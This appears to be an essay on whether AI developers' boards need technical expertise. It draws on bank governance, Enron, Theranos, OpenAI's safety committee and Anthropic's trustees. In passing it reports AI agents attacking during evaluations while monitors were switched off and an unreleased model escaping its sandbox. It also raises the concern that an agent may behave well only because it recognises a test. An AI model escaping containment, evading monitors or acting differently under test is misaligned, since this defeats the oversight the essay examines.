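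Banks resemble AI developers in that the owners of both profit from taking risks, while other people bear some of the harm if things go wrong. But regulators require banks to hold capital against losses and send examiners to inspect them. AI developers have no equivalent buffer, and the harm that Christiano fears most, a permanent loss of control over AI, would not show up in a share price in time to warn anyone. The bank studies therefore help explain directors' incentives, but their percentages don't apply to AI.

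### What OpenAI's committee did in 2026

OpenAI is the best available test of whether expertise helps in a crisis, because its safety committee had expert members before the Hugging Face attack. Zico Kolter had chaired it for almost two years, and Paul Nakasone was also a member. The company's monitors still did not run during the evaluations in which the agents attacked. The committee may not have asked where monitoring was switched off, or it may have received an incomplete answer.

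In August, OpenAI slowed its training and was moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, Heath (2026) reported for TIME in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, the company also slowed training because of an early sign that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy.

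Sam Altman announced the pause, saying it kept the company's commitment to step in when its models' abilities outpaced its safety work. Reports of his announcement do not describe any role for the committee, which may have asked for the pause, approved it or only been told about it.

OpenAI released Astra in early September. 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) noted that the committee had the final say over the release and that OpenAI did not answer questions about Kolter's position on the recent incidents. The committee evidently did not stop the release, but it is unclear whether it set any conditions.

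On 28 September OpenAI said it was delaying its latest model and pausing that model's training and testing, according to WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). Christiano had joined the committee 19 days earlier, hoping to "help provide expertise and assistance". He may have influenced the decision, but OpenAI had already paused once in August, before he joined, though Kolter was on the committee both times.

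Expertise may have helped here, since the company with the most expert committee twice slowed its own work. But it is equally possible that managers acted because their agents kept causing trouble. To tell which, outsiders would need to know when the committee heard about each incident and what it asked for. Kolter's testimony that the committee had twice requested a delay to a model became public only because Elon Musk had sued.

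For the other companies, even the sequence of events inside the board is unknown. It is unclear what the directors of Anthropic, Google and Meta did about the safety of their own agents in the same months, so outsiders can't tell whether boards with more expertise reacted sooner. Anthropic's silence is especially hard to interpret. Kevin Frazier doubts whether its managers must defer to the board on a dangerous release, so its directors may not have had a decision to make.

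### What each substitute can supply

| Substitute | Knowledge it supplies | Who selects and pays | What a non-expert board still cannot judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff who report to the board | Daily experience of the models and their failures | Management, unless the board takes over these decisions | Whether the report leaves out something important |
| Paid advisers | A specialist's opinion, often with experience of other companies | The board can choose; the company pays | Whether it has hired the right specialist |
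| Embedded outside evaluators | First-hand tests of the models and contact with engineers | The developer grants access; funding varies | Whether the tests looked for the right dangers |
| External auditors | Evidence on whether the company followed its rules | Usually the company | Whether the rules are strict enough |
| Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports | Criticism of the company's own case that its models are safe | Anthropic appears to choose; the Trust's role is unclear | Whether to believe the company or the reviewer |

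Staff who report directly to the board know the most but also depend most on management. The security chiefs in the study by Lowry and colleagues already had direct access to boards. The researchers asked another 33 security chiefs what share of their peers filtered their reports to make themselves or their bosses look better, and the median answer was 40%. Most non-expert directors doubted that this happened.

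Management can also reorganise the staff on whom directors rely. In August the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Even a harmless reorganisation could cut the committee off from the people who know why a test was worrying. A board could reduce this risk by taking the power to approve the safety chief's appointment, pay and dismissal, much as Meta's privacy committee controls the removal of the company's privacy officers. This would protect an honest safety chief, but directors could still fail to recognise a bad one.

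A board can hire its own advisers, whose careers do not depend on the chief executive. When OpenAI formed its safety committee in May 2024, the company said it would consult Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, and John Carlin, a former national security official at the Justice Department. Both had useful experience, but neither was a machine-learning researcher, and nor were any of the committee's first directors. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert if they chose the expert with reasonable care. Directors must therefore know enough to tell which kind of expert they need.

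Lowry and colleagues describe a case in which it took an expert director to see that a company needed an outside assessor. The director, who ran another company's IT department, suggested an independent review of the company's security. When the other directors asked what the worry was, the director replied, "I don't know what to be worried about if I don't know." The board went ahead, and the company's security chief later admitted that the review had forced real improvements and would not have happened without the director's suggestion.

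Embedded evaluators work for an outside organisation but spend long periods inside a developer, with access to its staff and unreleased models. They can notice things that are left out of formal reports. METR, a nonprofit that grew out of a team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center, has tested models for several developers and says it does not take payment for evaluations. Britain's AI Security Institute is publicly funded. Both arrangements are better than being paid by the company under test, but a developer can still decide how much access to give evaluators and whether to invite them back. The OpenAI Foundation plans to fund independent testing, but it would have a financial interest in the results.

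Even an honestly reported test result needs interpretation. A former finance chief could learn to ask how many times the evaluators ran an agent, because a short test may miss a rare failure. Such a director would find it much harder to judge whether the agent behaved well only because it recognised the test, since more runs would not settle that.

Financial auditing is the best model for external auditors of AI developers. US law makes a listed company's audit committee responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing its accountants, and a public regulator inspects the accountants' work. Congress created that system after the collapse of the energy company Enron, which in 2000 had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. AI auditing has no such regulator or common standards, and an auditor who hoped to sell a developer other work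 would have the same incentive to go easy on it that Andersen had with Enron.

An AI auditor could tell directors whether the company had followed its safety policy, such as whether it ran every required test before a release. That would have helped at OpenAI in July if a rule had required monitoring during evaluations. But a company can comply fully with a policy that misses the main danger. The EU's code of practice goes further by asking signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with exceptions such as when a company cannot find qualified evaluators.

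Anthropic's arrangement is the most relevant to a board without experts. Since February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy has called for regular risk reports, which describe the dangers of its models and why the company thinks they are under control. The policy also calls for outside experts to review these reports in some circumstances. A good review would give the trustees a second opinion that they can't get from each other. But its value would depend on whether the trustees can order a review when management has not, choose the reviewer and speak to that person alone. It is unclear whether the policy gives them any of these rights.

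The trustees would also need to decide what to do with a critical review. If the reviewer said that Anthropic had underestimated a risk and Dario Amodei replied that the reviewer had misread the data, the trustees might hire a third expert. That would give them a majority opinion, but the majority could share a mistaken assumption. A trustee with a research background could read the disputed section and ask each side what evidence would change its mind.

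### Whether judgement matters more than expertise

The strongest argument for general judgement is that directors need to notice when an executive is avoiding a question, insist on an answer and accept the consequences of acting on it. They rarely need to discover a technical problem themselves. Independence and courage matter more for this work than technical expertise. The bank studies offer some support, since independent boards were associated with lower risk and financial experts with higher risk.

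Enron also shows that expertise on a board does not guarantee good oversight. The chair of its audit committee, Robert Jaedicke, was a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school. A Senate investigation found that Enron's auditors had told the committee that some of the company's accounting was high-risk, but the directors did not stop it.

Good procedures can also partly make up for missing expertise. *Risk governance*, a study of large US banks, found that those whose boards adopted formal practices for deciding how much risk to accept performed better and had lower tail risk. A board can set a limit and ask every quarter whether the bank is within it without needing a mathematician.

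Relying on one expert director might be especially unwise in AI safety. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board in 2023, told WBOI that there was no "settled science" of how to develop AI safely, and that all the companies were "kind of improvising". An expert in an unsettled field can be confidently wrong. The other directors may also stop asking questions once someone with better credentials says he is satisfied.

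These are good reasons not to rely on an expert alone, but weaker reasons for having none. Directors need to know what they are judging, and in cybersecurity the non-experts often depended on the executives they were overseeing to tell them. Theranos, the American blood-testing company, is the opposite case to Enron. Its directors in 2013 included two former secretaries of state and a former defence secretary, all with long experience of serious decisions, but no specialist in laboratory tests. Its machines did not work as it claimed, and a jury later convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors. Holmes also controlled the shareholders' votes, so more expertise on the board might not have been enough.

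The lack of settled science also makes expertise on the board more necessary. A finance chief on an audit committee can rely on accounting standards refined over decades. If AI had equally good standards, a careful non-expert could check whether a company met them. Until it does, directors have to judge whether the test itself was any good, which is the part of the job that most needs an expert.

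Minton and colleagues' result also may not apply to safety specialists. The experts they studied were mostly financiers and served banks' shareholders. Kolter and Christiano have spent much of their careers looking for ways AI systems fail, and they owe their duties to a charity. The bank data don't show how people like them would behave on a board, or how much their behavior would change if they also had to answer to investors.

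How much a gap in expertise matters therefore depends on which kind of failure a board is likely to face. If engineers clearly warned that a model was dangerous and the chief executive wanted to release it anyway, an independent former judge might be a better director than a researcher who hoped to work with the company again. If the engineers disagreed about ambiguous results, the judge would probably have to rely on whoever explained them best.

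The monitoring gap at OpenAI falls between these cases. Anyone could have asked whether the monitors were always on, and an experienced auditor might have been the most likely to ask. Knowing that it was dangerous to have them off during an internal test required some understanding of what the agents could do. OpenAI's committee had members with that understanding, but the gap still existed in July.
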